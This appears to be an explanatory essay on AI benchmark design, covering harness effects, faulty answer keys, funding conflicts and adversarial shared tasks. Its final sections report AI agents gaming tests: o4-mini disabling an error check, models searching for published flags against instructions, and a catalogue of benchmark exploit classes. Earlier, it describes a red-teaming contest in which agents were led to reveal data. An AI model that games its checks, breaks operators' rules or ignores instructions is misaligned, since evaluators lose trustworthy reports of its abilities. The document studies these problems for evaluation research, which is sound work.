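| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations instead of losing the earlier parts. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $18,800, compared with $26,100 for the run that scored 62.7 per cent.

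Astra's 62.7 per cent is the score to compare with other models' results on the Standard harness. Its 99.9 per cent measures how well it plays with OpenAI's memory features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many news stories, including TNW's own, had compared the 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8 came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with 62.7, which is still a very large improvement.

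OpenAI had criticised the Standard harness before the launch. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed long histories, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings that customers use.

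This is a good argument for someone deciding whether to buy the product. It is weaker for comparing developers, because each model would need an equally good adapter and the test would partly measure the skill of the engineers who built the adapters. According to TNW, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, but completed every level when used with a harness from Nvidia. Astra's score of 99.9 per cent is therefore poor evidence that Astra is better than Opus 5.

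A shared harness can also favor some models over others. If one developer trains its model to rely on earlier reasoning and another trains its model to write good notes, a harness that discards the reasoning hurts the first model more. ARC Prize has decided to publish both kinds of score, clearly labeled, which is better than choosing one.

### A rulebook for a sealed exam

The sealed exam proposed by Cruz and Aji, which they call an LLM Olympiad, would fix these conditions in advance. It has six steps:

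1. The organisers publish the rules, including the limits on time and length, the scoring policy and what they will release afterwards.
2. Researchers propose tasks. A committee selects and checks them, and people who wrote tasks may not enter a model.
3. The committee seals the tasks in an encrypted file and publishes the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone later changes the file, the code will no longer match.
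4. Entrants submit their models and may not change them afterwards.
5. The organisers run every entry on one harness.
6. They publish the scores for each task, followed by the tasks, the scoring code and the harness.

Entrants at TREC get new topics but know what kind of task to expect. In the Olympiad, they would not know in advance whether the task was extracting facts, reasoning or something else, so they could not build a system for just one kind of task.

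**Budgets** come first among the detailed rules because most models do better with more time. On the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6 per cent at medium effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum effort. Cruz and Aji's sample rules allow 12,000 characters of input, 1,000 characters of output and 30 seconds for each item. Epoch's FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, limits the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that a model can read and write. The model must answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, and the attempt ends at a million. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the full instructions.

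Retries can raise a score without any change in the model. If a model has a 0.5 probability of solving each problem on each attempt, and it gets three independent attempts but needs only one success, its expected score is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. Cruz and Aji suggest at most one retry, and only after a temporary technical failure such as a lost connection.

Organisers setting the **number of runs** can either turn off the randomness in a model's answers or average a fixed number of attempts. On the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. ARC Prize's table gives one score for each setting without a margin of error, so readers cannot tell how much of this odd result was chance.

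The organisers also record the exact **version** of each model and its settings. Finally, they use separate **tracks** for models and whole systems. Models in the first track run with as little additional software as possible. Systems may also use tools, but the sample rules allow only three searches per item, all in a document collection supplied by the organisers. The organisers log every call.

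Cruz and Aji claim that under a single harness, differences in score reflect differences in models. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest this is too optimistic, since the harness can suit some models better than others. The choice of tasks can also favor some models. A first exam would have only five to ten tasks, so the ranking might depend on which abilities the committee included. Nobody has yet tried the proposal.

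### Models behind an endpoint

A developer that keeps its model private can still enter by providing an endpoint, an internet address that receives questions and returns the model's answers. The developer names the exact version and promises not to change it during the test.

The organisers cannot verify that promise because they see only the endpoint's answers. The endpoint could pass difficult questions to another model or use a forbidden search tool. As a partial check, the harness could send a few questions twice. If the endpoint converts 3/4 to 75% the first time and to 0.75% the second, the organisers record an inconsistency. But ordinary randomness can also cause inconsistent answers, and an endpoint that uses a forbidden tool every time could pass the check. Cruz and Aji therefore propose a separate ranking for closed models and describe its results as less certain. This is honest,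 but it leaves out the comparison many readers want, between the best open and the best closed models.

Endpoints also make it harder to keep the questions secret, because the developer receives them as soon as the test begins. This does little harm if the model is truly frozen and the test is short. However, Cruz and Aji want the organisers to rerun every entry after fixing a bug, and by then a closed model's developer could have studied the questions. If only the scoring code was wrong, the organisers can rescore the original answers instead of rerunning the models, provided they saved them all. If the questions or the harness were wrong, they would need new questions that developers had not seen.

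### When the test is wrong

Strict rules do not help if the answer key is wrong. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an earlier test. Three experts checked each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of those 500, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them.

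In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for work beyond the description. One description covered a single bug, but its tests covered three.

About 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set, are faulty. If a model could not solve any of them without inside knowledge, its highest fair score would be about 84 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, a sign of contamination. The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it provided little evidence about tests that accept wrong repairs.

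OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents examined these in detail, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken. In a parallel review, five engineers examined each task, and 249 were judged broken. The audit also found tests that were too lenient, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all the public tasks.

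OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation five months after making it. The true share could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, other researchers cannot remove the broken tasks and recalculate the scores.

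Epoch AI chose to repair FrontierMath after an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It disclosed this on 11 May 2026 in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After people had checked the flags, Epoch released a second version on 12 June, with 135 of the original 350 problems corrected and 12 removed. The review had therefore found errors in 42 per cent of the set. The old version stayed online, labelled "v1, old". Scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which repeats Epoch's announcements.

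Scores from the two versions are not comparable. The hardest part of FrontierMath shrank from 50 problems to 43. If a model had solved 20 of the 50 and none of the seven that Epoch removed, its score would rise from 40 to 46.5 per cent with no new solutions.

A correction can also change the order of the models. Cruz and Aji cite a cleaned version of GSM8k, the school arithmetic test. Faulty problems in the original had hidden a difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B. The two models made the same number of errors on the original, but on the corrected version Llama made eight times as many as Claude.

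Organisers who find a fault in a test should disclose it, repair the test and rescore every system. Epoch disclosed the problem a month before it had new scores, so readers knew not to rely on the old ones. Organisers should also give the repaired test a new version number and publish a list of the changes, waiting if the questions are still secret.

Organisers should rescore every model, because checking only one model's failures favours that model. Suppose the answer key has ten errors, five that each take a point from model A and five that each take a point from model B. If the organisers check only the questions that A got wrong, A gains five points and B gains none. They should look for errors in the whole test, including questions that every model appeared to answer correctly. Older models may no longer be available, and Epoch first recalculated scores only for a selection of notable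 models. If a model has no new score, organisers should keep its old score, label it with the old test version, and leave the model out of the new ranking.

Developers should follow the same rule when they revise their own figures. TNW reports that the magazine Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found that five figures had changed. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 to 2 per cent and back again. The changes may have been justified, but readers could not judge that without an explanation.

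### Who pays, who sees the questions and who may publish

OpenAI was auditing tests used to compare its own models with others. The faults it described seem real, and the engineers' review supports this, but an organiser without a model in the comparison would have had less reason to favour a particular result.

NIST is in that position at TREC, where no entrant pays for early access to the topics or decides whether a result appears.

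OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems of the FrontierMath benchmark and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch planned to withhold. Epoch may test any company's model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI therefore had access to the test that its competitors lacked.

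Epoch also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing the test in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was funding the work, and Epoch admitted that it should have told them more. In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that the material would not be used for training.

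None of this shows that OpenAI misused its access. Comparing a model's scores on the 50 withheld problems with its scores on the rest is a partial check. But if a model solves half of the 50, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the check would miss a small advantage. OpenAI could also practise on the withheld problems, since it had their full text. The page for the corrected version now states who funded the test and that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of it.

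National AI institutes also test models independently. In late 2024, the US and UK institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Governments paid the testers, so no developer funded the test of its own model. But the developers provided access voluntarily, and one that disliked the published results could refuse access to its next model. Each test also examined a single new model, with older ones for reference, and was not open to every developer under the same rules.

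## Shared tasks in which attackers take part

People who produce spam, faked voices and machine-written text notice when a detector starts to work and look for ways around it. Their material therefore changes in response to detectors, unlike the news articles used to test a search engine. A fixed test set of such material measures how well a detector handles the attacks that existed when the organisers collected the set. A filter that catches 99 per cent of last year's spam may catch much less next year, after spammers have had time to test their messages against it.

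Campaigns differ in how much they let the attacker respond. Some only replay old attacks, while others accept attacks as entries and run them against the other entrants' defences.

### The threat model

A threat model describes what the organisers assume an adversary knows, wants and can do. Organisers have to specify four parts of it before scores are meaningful.

Organisers must decide how much the attacker knows. An attacker may have the defender's full code, may only be able to send inputs and see the answers, or may know nothing about the defence. Organisers must also set the number of tries, since an attack that rarely works on the first attempt may be almost certain to work after a thousand. They need to limit how far an attacker can alter an input, because otherwise replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog would count as fooling the classifier. They must also define the attacker's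 goal, since making a classifier give any wrong answer is easier than making it give one particular wrong answer.

Two defences tested under different threat models cannot be compared, even if both scores are percentages on the same images.

### Recorded attacks: spam at TREC

TREC's Spam track ran from 2005 to 2007. Cormack and Lynam, in *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, describe a test that imitates an ordinary mailbox. The organisers' software passes emails to a filter one at a time, in order of arrival. The filter labels each message as spam or "ham" (wanted mail) and scores how likely it is to be spam. The software then gives the filter the correct label, as an ideal user would, so the filter can learn from it before the next message and adapt to new kinds of spam during the test.

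Few people are willing to publish their email, so the track used both public and private mail. For the public set in 2005, the organisers took about 43,000 messages that a US regulator had released from the accounts of employees at Enron, the failed energy company. They added about 50,000 recent spam messages and rewrote the headers to make the spam appear to have reached Enron in 2001 and 2002. This could easily have caused leakage, so the organisers trained two filters on the mail, looked at what the filters had learned, and removed clues such as incorrect daylight saving time. The owners of the private mail ran the entrants' filters themselves.

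The main measure was 1 minus the AUC used in the medical contests. This is the share of pairs, each made up of one spam message and one wanted message, that a filter puts in the wrong order. Cormack and Lynam did not report plain accuracy, because losing a wanted message usually does far more harm than letting a spam message through.

The best of the 53 filters in 2005, from the Jozef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, had an error of 0.051 per cent on the four main sets of mail combined, meaning that it put about one pair of messages in 2,000 in the wrong order. When the threshold was set so that one wanted message in a thousand went to the spam folder, the filter let through 3.8 per cent of the spam.

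Real users do not correct their filters immediately, so in 2006 the TREC Spam Track added a test in which the correct answers arrived only after a delay, typically of 500 to 1,000 messages. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* reports that, on the English public mail, the filter with the lowest error under immediate feedback had roughly three times as much error with the delay, rising from 0.054 to 0.167 per cent.

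Cormack (2007), in *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, concluded that the new mail was no harder to filter than the old and that spammers had not defeated content-based filters. Part of the evidence came from two people whose mail the track had used in both years. But the filters had changed too, and better filters can hide an increase in the difficulty of detecting spam. The Slovenian institute entered similar filters both times, so its results offer a rough check. Its error rose from 0.069 to 0.081 per cent on one person's mail and fell from 0.285 to 0.163 per cent on the other's. This fits Cormack's conclusion, although running an unchanged filter on both years' mail, as Cornell did with SMART, would have been more convincing.

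Even that would have shown little about how spammers would respond to the filters in the test. The spammers had written their messages to get past the filters in use at the time, and had no reason to care about experimental software at TREC. The 2007 track used more natural mail, but it was still recorded. According to Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*, the track's public set contained all 75,419 messages that reached one server between April and July of that year.

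A live test gets closer to current spam. Virus Bulletin's *MIT Spam Conference 2007* (2007) describes plans for a Live Spam Challenge at another conference that August, in which filters would compete for 24 hours on mail as it arrived. However, nobody can repeat such a test with a new filter. Cormack and Lynam had fixed the sequence of messages in advance so that results would be repeatable. A day also gives spammers very little time to notice a new filter and change their methods.

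### Unfamiliar attacks: fake speech in ASVspoof

ASVspoof, a series of fake-speech detection contests that began in 2015, tests detectors on kinds of attack that are absent from their training data. For the 2021 edition, the organisers supplied no training data that matched the test. They explained in *ASVspoof 2021* (2021) that this reflected real conditions, in which nobody can predict with confidence what fake speech will be like.

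*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) sets out an unusually explicit threat model for the fifth edition. In the first track, the attacker has recordings of the victim's voice, perhaps from social media, and uses public data and tools to make fake recordings to post online. In the second track, the attacker plays fake speech directly into a telephone line to fool a speaker verification system, which checks whether callers are who they claim to be.

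| Part of the data | Genuine recordings | Fake recordings | Types of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 18,797 | 163,560 | 8 |
| Development | 31,334 | 109,616 | 8 |
| Evaluation (first track) | 138,688 | 542,086 | 16 |

The three parts share no speakers or attack types, but seven of the 16 evaluation attacks build on systems from the development set, which weakens the separation. A detector that did well on those seven might have learned to recognise the underlying systems.

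Attackers could also practise against detectors, though not the ones that would enter the contest. One group of volunteers produced fake speech, which the organisers used to train stand-in detectors. A second group tested its own fakes on these stand-ins and adjusted its methods before producing the final recordings.

For the first track, the organisers combined two error rates into a detection cost:

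cost = 1.9 × (share of genuine speech rejected) + (share of fake speech accepted)

The factor 1.9 comes from assuming that accepting a fake counts ten times as much as rejecting a genuine recording and that 5 per cent of recordings are fake, which gives (1/10) × (0.95/0.05). A detector that rejects 5 per cent of genuine speech and accepts 10 per cent of the fakes has a cost of 0.195. With a more lenient threshold, it might reject 2 per cent and accept 20 per cent, for a cost of 0.238. The official score used whichever threshold gave the lowest cost on the test data. In real use nobody knows that threshold beforehand, especially when the attacks are new, so the score makes detectors look somewhat better than they would be in use. Wang and colleagues also calculated the cost at a threshold fixed in advance.

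The organisers' own speaker verification system had an equal error rate of 5 per cent with ordinary impostors, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates were equal, it rejected 5 per cent of genuine speakers and accepted 5 per cent of impostors. Fake speech pushed the rate much higher. The attacks also made the organisers' baseline detectors much less accurate, but entries from the 54 participants improved substantially on those baselines.

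Some of that improvement may be due to how the organisers made the attacks. The two baseline detectors had the same designs as two of the stand-ins the attackers had practised on. An entrant with a different design may have benefited because no attacker had prepared for it.

The organisers did not give entrants the detailed recipes for the attacks, to avoid leakage. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) lists the partly undisclosed attack methods among the edition's limitations because they make the work harder to reproduce. Secrecy in most shared tasks hides only the answers, but here other researchers also cannot easily make more test data of the same kind.

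### Disguising an author

PAN, a group of shared tasks on text analysis within CLEF, ran an author obfuscation task from 2016 to 2018 in which the entrants were the attackers. Each entrant's program received a document and other texts by the same author. *Overview of the Cross-Domain Authorship Verification* defines the task as rewriting the document so that nobody can identify its author. The opponents were authorship verifiers, programs that decide whether the same person wrote two texts.

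PAN's organisers already had plenty of verifiers, because they could rerun the software that earlier entrants had submitted through TIRA. In *Overview of the Author Obfuscation Task at PAN 2018*, Potthast, Schremmer and colleagues (2018) tested seven obfuscators, two of them new that year, against 44 verifiers from the 2013 to 2015 contests.

Each obfuscator was judged on three qualities. It is safe if verifiers can no longer recognise the author, sound if the text keeps its meaning, and sensible if the result is readable. Software measured safety, and people graded examples for the other two. All three are necessary because a program could achieve safety alone by returning a blank page.

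The first round had already shown that the verifiers were fragile. Potthast, Hagen and Stein reported in 2016 that when verifiers had correctly attributed a pair of texts to one author, rewriting by the best of three obfuscators changed their decision in about 47 per cent of cases on average.

That figure is better evidence about existing verifiers than about whether disguise works in the long run. The verifiers were built before the obfuscation contest, so their developers had not prepared for deliberate disguise and had no chance to respond to it. Someone who relied on an obfuscation program to stay anonymous would face verifiers built later, possibly trained on that program's output.

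### Attacks and defences that meet each other

In 2017, Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, organised a contest in which participants supplied both the attacks and the defences. It was part of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, then called NIPS. The aim was to encourage new attacks on image classifiers and new defences against them (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*). The attacks used adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer.

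The organisers ran every defence against every team's attacks, on 5,000 images that the teams had not seen. Ninety-one attacks aimed for any wrong answer and 65 aimed for a particular one. A defence's score depended on its accuracy over all of them. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the entry that came first among 107 teams.

The Adversarial Vision Challenge of 2018 let attackers and defenders respond to each other during the contest. As the organisers explain in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), they ran submitted models and attacks against each other continuously. According to *Guessing Smart* (2018), by a team that entered an attack, each new entry faced the five best entries on the other side at that moment. Each evaluation used 200 small images from a set with 200 categories. For each image, the attacker could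 send the defence 1,000 trial versions and see only the label it returned for each.

In this contest, attackers could change an image as much as they liked, but the size of the change determined the score. The organisers measured it as a distance:

distance = √(Σ (new value − old value)²)

The sum covers all the colour values in the image. Changing 100 values by 0.1 each gives a distance of √(100 × 0.01) = 1, the same as changing a single value by 1. A defence's score was the smallest distance at which it failed, so a higher score meant that attackers had to alter the images more.

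*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) reports that its defence won a contest of about 2,000 submissions, with an average distance 11.41 per cent larger than the runner-up's. More than 60 teams took part, so an average team submitted roughly 30 times. So many submissions raised the risk of overfitting to the test images, as they would in an ordinary contest, but repeated entries were also how attackers learned about new defences and defenders about new attacks.

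When attacks improve during a shared task, a defence tested in the first week faces weaker attacks than one tested in the last week. Their scores cannot be compared unless the organisers run both defences against the same final set of attacks.

### Ranking by the mean or by the worst case

Running several attacks against several defences produces a matrix of results. With two attacks and two defences, for example, the matrix has four figures, each showing the share of items that one defence gets right under one attack.

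| Defence | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

A wins on the mean and B on the worst case. The mean is the right way to rank systems if attacks arrive in known proportions and attackers do not choose their method based on the defence. An email provider that faces thousands of spammers, most of whom send the same messages to everyone, is roughly in this position. Even then, the mean should weight each attack by its share of real traffic. A is better if attack 1 makes up more than 47 per cent of attempts, and B if it makes up less.

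A plain average over submitted attacks gives attack methods arbitrary weights, because a method counts once for each team that submits it. If three teams submit near copies of attack 1 and one team submits attack 2, A's mean rises to 0.80 and B's only to 0.705, although neither defence has changed. The 2017 defence ranking had this weakness, since many teams adopted the same method.

Ranking systems by their worst score is right when an attacker can find out which method works and use it every time. A thief trying to get past a bank's voice check could always use the attack against which system A scores 0.50, so its 0.90 against the other attack would not help. The ranking is less suitable when the result depends on one exotic attack that is too expensive to use in practice.

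Even the lowest score in a row can overstate how well a defence works, because an attacker with several tries may use attack 1 on one item and attack 2 on another. Defence A fails on 10 per cent of items under attack 1 and on 50 per cent under attack 2. If these are different items, an attacker who can try both succeeds on 60 per cent of them, and A's true score is 0.40. If the 10 per cent are all among the 50 per cent, the score stays at 0.50. For B the range is wider, from 0.38 to 0.66, so B could be the weaker defence. Organisers can calculate the true scores only if they keep the result for every item.

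A defence's worst score over the submitted attacks is only an upper bound on its security. Defence B's score of 0.66 shows that an attacker can reduce its score to that level, but another attack might reduce it to 0.20. A contest can therefore show that a defence is weak, but a good score shows only that these attackers did not find a better attack with the time and information they had.

The winning defence of 2017 shows how much a defence's accuracy can depend on what attackers know. The contest's attackers submitted their programs without knowing which defences they would face. Anish Athalye and Nicholas Carlini examined the published method behind the winning entry with full access to the model, and reported in 2018 that existing techniques reduced its accuracy to zero. The contest's result was valid under its own threat model, which gave attackers far less knowledge than Athalye and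 Carlini had.

### Generators and detectors of text

In April 2024, NIST began a pilot contest for programs that write text and programs that detect machine-written text. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes detection as a "constant cat-and-mouse game", in which generators get better at disguising their text and detectors get better at spotting it, each in response to the other. A NIST slide (2025) presents the aim as measuring the gap between two rising curves, one for each side.

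Generator teams received topics and sets of articles and had to produce summaries that looked human-written. Discriminator teams received summaries and had to score how likely each was to be AI-generated. Teams could enter on either side or both. If a team entered on both, NIST excluded its detector's results on text from its own generator, because a team has an unfair advantage in recognising text it generated.

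The main measures were the AUC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a detector's score and the correct answer. If a detector gives an AI text a score of 0.8, where 1 means certainly AI, its Brier score for that text is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. For some pairs of generator and detector, the Brier score was 0.99 or more, which means the detector rated machine-written summaries as almost certainly human.

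Iyer and colleagues found that some generators deceived most detectors and that some detectors recognised text from almost all generators. An average over all pairs of generators and detectors would not have shown this. Detectors also improved over the three rounds.

The pilot was too small to show how wide the gap is. In the first round, six outside teams submitted 27 sets of only ten summaries each. If a detector ranked one of the ten last instead of first, its AUC for that generator could fall by 0.1. The average may also have risen between rounds partly because weaker teams dropped out. Eleven outside teams entered detectors in the first round, eight of them in the second and six in the third. NIST presented the pilot as preparation for a larger study.

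NIST extended the format to images in 2025, and its 2026 text contest adds a third role, the "prompter", to the generators and discriminators. NIST has also scheduled a contest on image watermarks for October 2026. With watermarks, the defender can mark content when a system creates it instead of having to recognise it later.

PAN has a similar arrangement with ELOQUENT, another CLEF lab. ELOQUENT's participants produce machine-written text meant to pass as human, and PAN's participants try to detect it. *Overview of PAN 2024* (2024) reports that 34 teams took part in the detection task in its first year. Most of the software submitted to PAN is publicly available. In 2024 a detector received two texts, one human and one machine-written, and had to identify the machine-written one. This is easier than most real cases, where a teacher or editor has only one text and does not know whether a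 machine wrote any of it. From 2025 the organisers put more weight on disguised text and on text that people and machines had written together. NIST's first pilot had excluded such jointly written text.

### A public contest against AI agents

The largest contests of this kind now target AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act for a user. In 2025, the security company Gray Swan invited the public to make agents break their operators' rules, a practice known as red-teaming. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, for example by getting an agent to reveal data without authorisation.

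About 3.3 per cent of the attempts therefore worked. If each attempt independently had that chance of working, an attacker would succeed at least once 29 per cent of the time with ten tries and 97 per cent of the time with a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, and people learn from failure. Zou and colleagues found that nearly all the agents broke their rules in most of the tested ways within 10 to 100 attempts. For an agent that anyone can contact repeatedly, this result is much more useful than the overall success rate, which would fall if thousands of beginners joined the contest.

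Among the models of early 2025, larger or more capable ones were not much more resistant to attack. The attackers could adapt for weeks while the defences stayed the same, so the contest could not show how well the agents would have resisted if their developers had repaired them between rounds.

Zou and colleagues turned a selection of the successful attacks into a test for other models. Developers can use it to check quickly whether a new agent has known weaknesses, without paying for another contest. But once they train an agent against those attacks, a good score shows only that it resists the methods people used in 2025. Developers need new attackers to test it against new methods.

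## Systems that exploit the scoring or recognise the test

In most of the cases described so far, people exploited the test. Narayanan's team looked up answers on Flickr, and Baidu's team opened extra accounts. The programs they entered only returned output and could not have searched for the answers themselves.

To repair software or break into a practice server during a test, an AI agent has to run commands, read files and often use the internet. This access may also let it find the answer or interfere with the scoring. Getting a high score this way, without doing the task that the score should measure, is called reward hacking. Many evaluators call it cheating, though the word need not imply an intention to deceive.

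A system can learn to exploit the scoring without its developer intending it. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program checks the results, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. If a shortcut passes the check, training reinforces it too. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* links reward hacking, the use of such shortcuts, to this kind of training.

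NIST distinguishes two forms of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent finds information during the test that reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough, rather than having seen it in training. In grader gaming, the agent exploits a gap in the scoring. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to fix the cause of a software error but passed by disabling the check that reported the error.

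### What an attacker can exploit on request

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, audited ten popular agent benchmarks with BenchJack, a program that uses a coding agent to attack a benchmark. BenchJack first maps how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, then searches for known types of flaw and builds an automated exploit that tries to get the highest score without solving any tasks. The exploit must run through the official harness and may use only the information and actions available to a tested model.

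BenchJack found 219 flaws, which fall into eight classes:

- The agent and the scorer share an environment.
- The agent can reach the answers.
- The scorer runs code that the agent supplies.
- Text in an answer can sway an LLM judge.
- The scorer accepts text that only loosely matches the answer.
- The scoring rules leave out part of the task.
- The scorer trusts results that the agent could have altered.
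- The agent has more permissions than it needs.

The exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The number of flaws, 219, is a poor guide to how serious the problem is, because most flaws affected either one task or all of them, and one flaw that affects every task is enough to make a whole benchmark exploitable.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a second audit, covering 1,860 terminal tasks from five collections. In a terminal task, an agent works by typing commands. The researchers told three models to find shortcuts that would pass the scorer, without letting them read its code. An LLM judge then separated the exploits from the legitimate solutions. At least one model found an exploit in 409 tasks, or 22 per cent.

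One of these tasks asked for a program that reports disk health from diagnostic data. An agent wrote a program that ignored the data and guessed from the file names, and the scorer accepted it. People checked the first 49 tasks in which the judge had found an exploit and agreed with the judge each time. If those 49 are typical, the judge was probably wrong about fewer than 6 per cent of the 409.

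Zeng and colleagues found exploits in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, while BenchJack's exploit worked on almost all of the 89 tasks in the version of Terminal-Bench it attacked. The difference is probably because BenchJack could study the benchmark's code before attacking it. Like a defence's score, the share of tasks found to be exploitable therefore depends on what the attacker knows.

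In both audits, the attackers had instructions to cheat. A benchmark full of loopholes can still produce valid scores if the tested models don't exploit them.

### What models do unprompted

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models from seven developers on 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions. In each puzzle, the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to find a secret string, called a flag. The models could search the web, where many former competitors have published their solutions.

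Researchers at the security company Dreadnode ran every model with each of three prompts. The baseline prompt did not mention cheating. The standard prompt told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the flag or the solution. The severe prompt listed the prohibited actions, stated that the evaluation was monitored, and threatened automatic failure.

An LLM judge read the full record (the trace or transcript) of each attempt, and a second program searched it for suspicious patterns. When the two disagreed, the judge reconsidered the case, and a person settled the remaining cases.

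| Prompt | Passes | Passes with cheating | Tasks with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 33.0% |
| Standard | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 18.6% |
| Severe | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 8.5% |

The standard row covers 21 models because one run contained no valid attempts. At baseline, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The exception, an older DeepSeek model, passed no tasks. Instructions greatly reduced cheating, but under the severe prompt eight models still passed at least one task by cheating.

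Cheating also hid differences between models, as these results show. A clean pass is one without any sign of cheating.

| Model | Baseline passes | Clean | Standard-prompt passes | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 17 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 19 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 11 | 9 |

Three models tie at 19 baseline passes, but their clean passes range from 8 to 15. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting the share of clean passes, which they call the solve rate. It is a better measure than the raw pass rate, but it can understate a model's ability when the model chooses to cheat on puzzles it could solve. Claude Opus 4.8 had only 8 clean passes at baseline but 20 with the standard prompt, so it could evidently solve most of the puzzles it had cheated on.

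Each model attempted each task only once per condition. The researchers estimate that chance alone can change a model's result by about four tasks out of 23, so the smaller differences in the table may be random.

It is also debatable whether looking up a solution is cheating when nobody has forbidden it, since a baseline agent with a search tool arguably used what it was given. The score is still wrong as a measure of hacking skill, which is a problem for anyone comparing the models.

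### Why NIST found so much less

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation searched its own old Cybench logs in 2025 and found successful cheating in 0.3 per cent of them. This does not contradict the 37.1 per cent figure, because the two figures measure different things.

NIST's figure is a share of all attempts, while Dreadnode's is a share of passes. In Dreadnode's baseline, 78 of 506 attempts ended in a cheated pass, so the comparable figure is 15.4 per cent, which is still about fifty times NIST's.

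The researchers also counted cheating differently. CAISI, the NIST centre, counted a log only if the model had solved the task with a solution found online, and people confirmed each case. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a pass as cheated if the model had searched for the published solution, even without proof that it had found one. The search may therefore not have helped in some of their 78 passes. NIST calls its figure a lower bound, and CAISI found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones.

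The models and tools had also changed. Only o3 and GPT-5, two of the newest models in CAISI's logs, succeeded this way, in four cases altogether. They reached the web through general programming tools, whereas Dreadnode gave its agents a search tool. Running o3 and GPT-5 in Dreadnode's harness would show how much of the gap comes from newer models. Until somebody does this, the two results are weak evidence that cheating has become more common.

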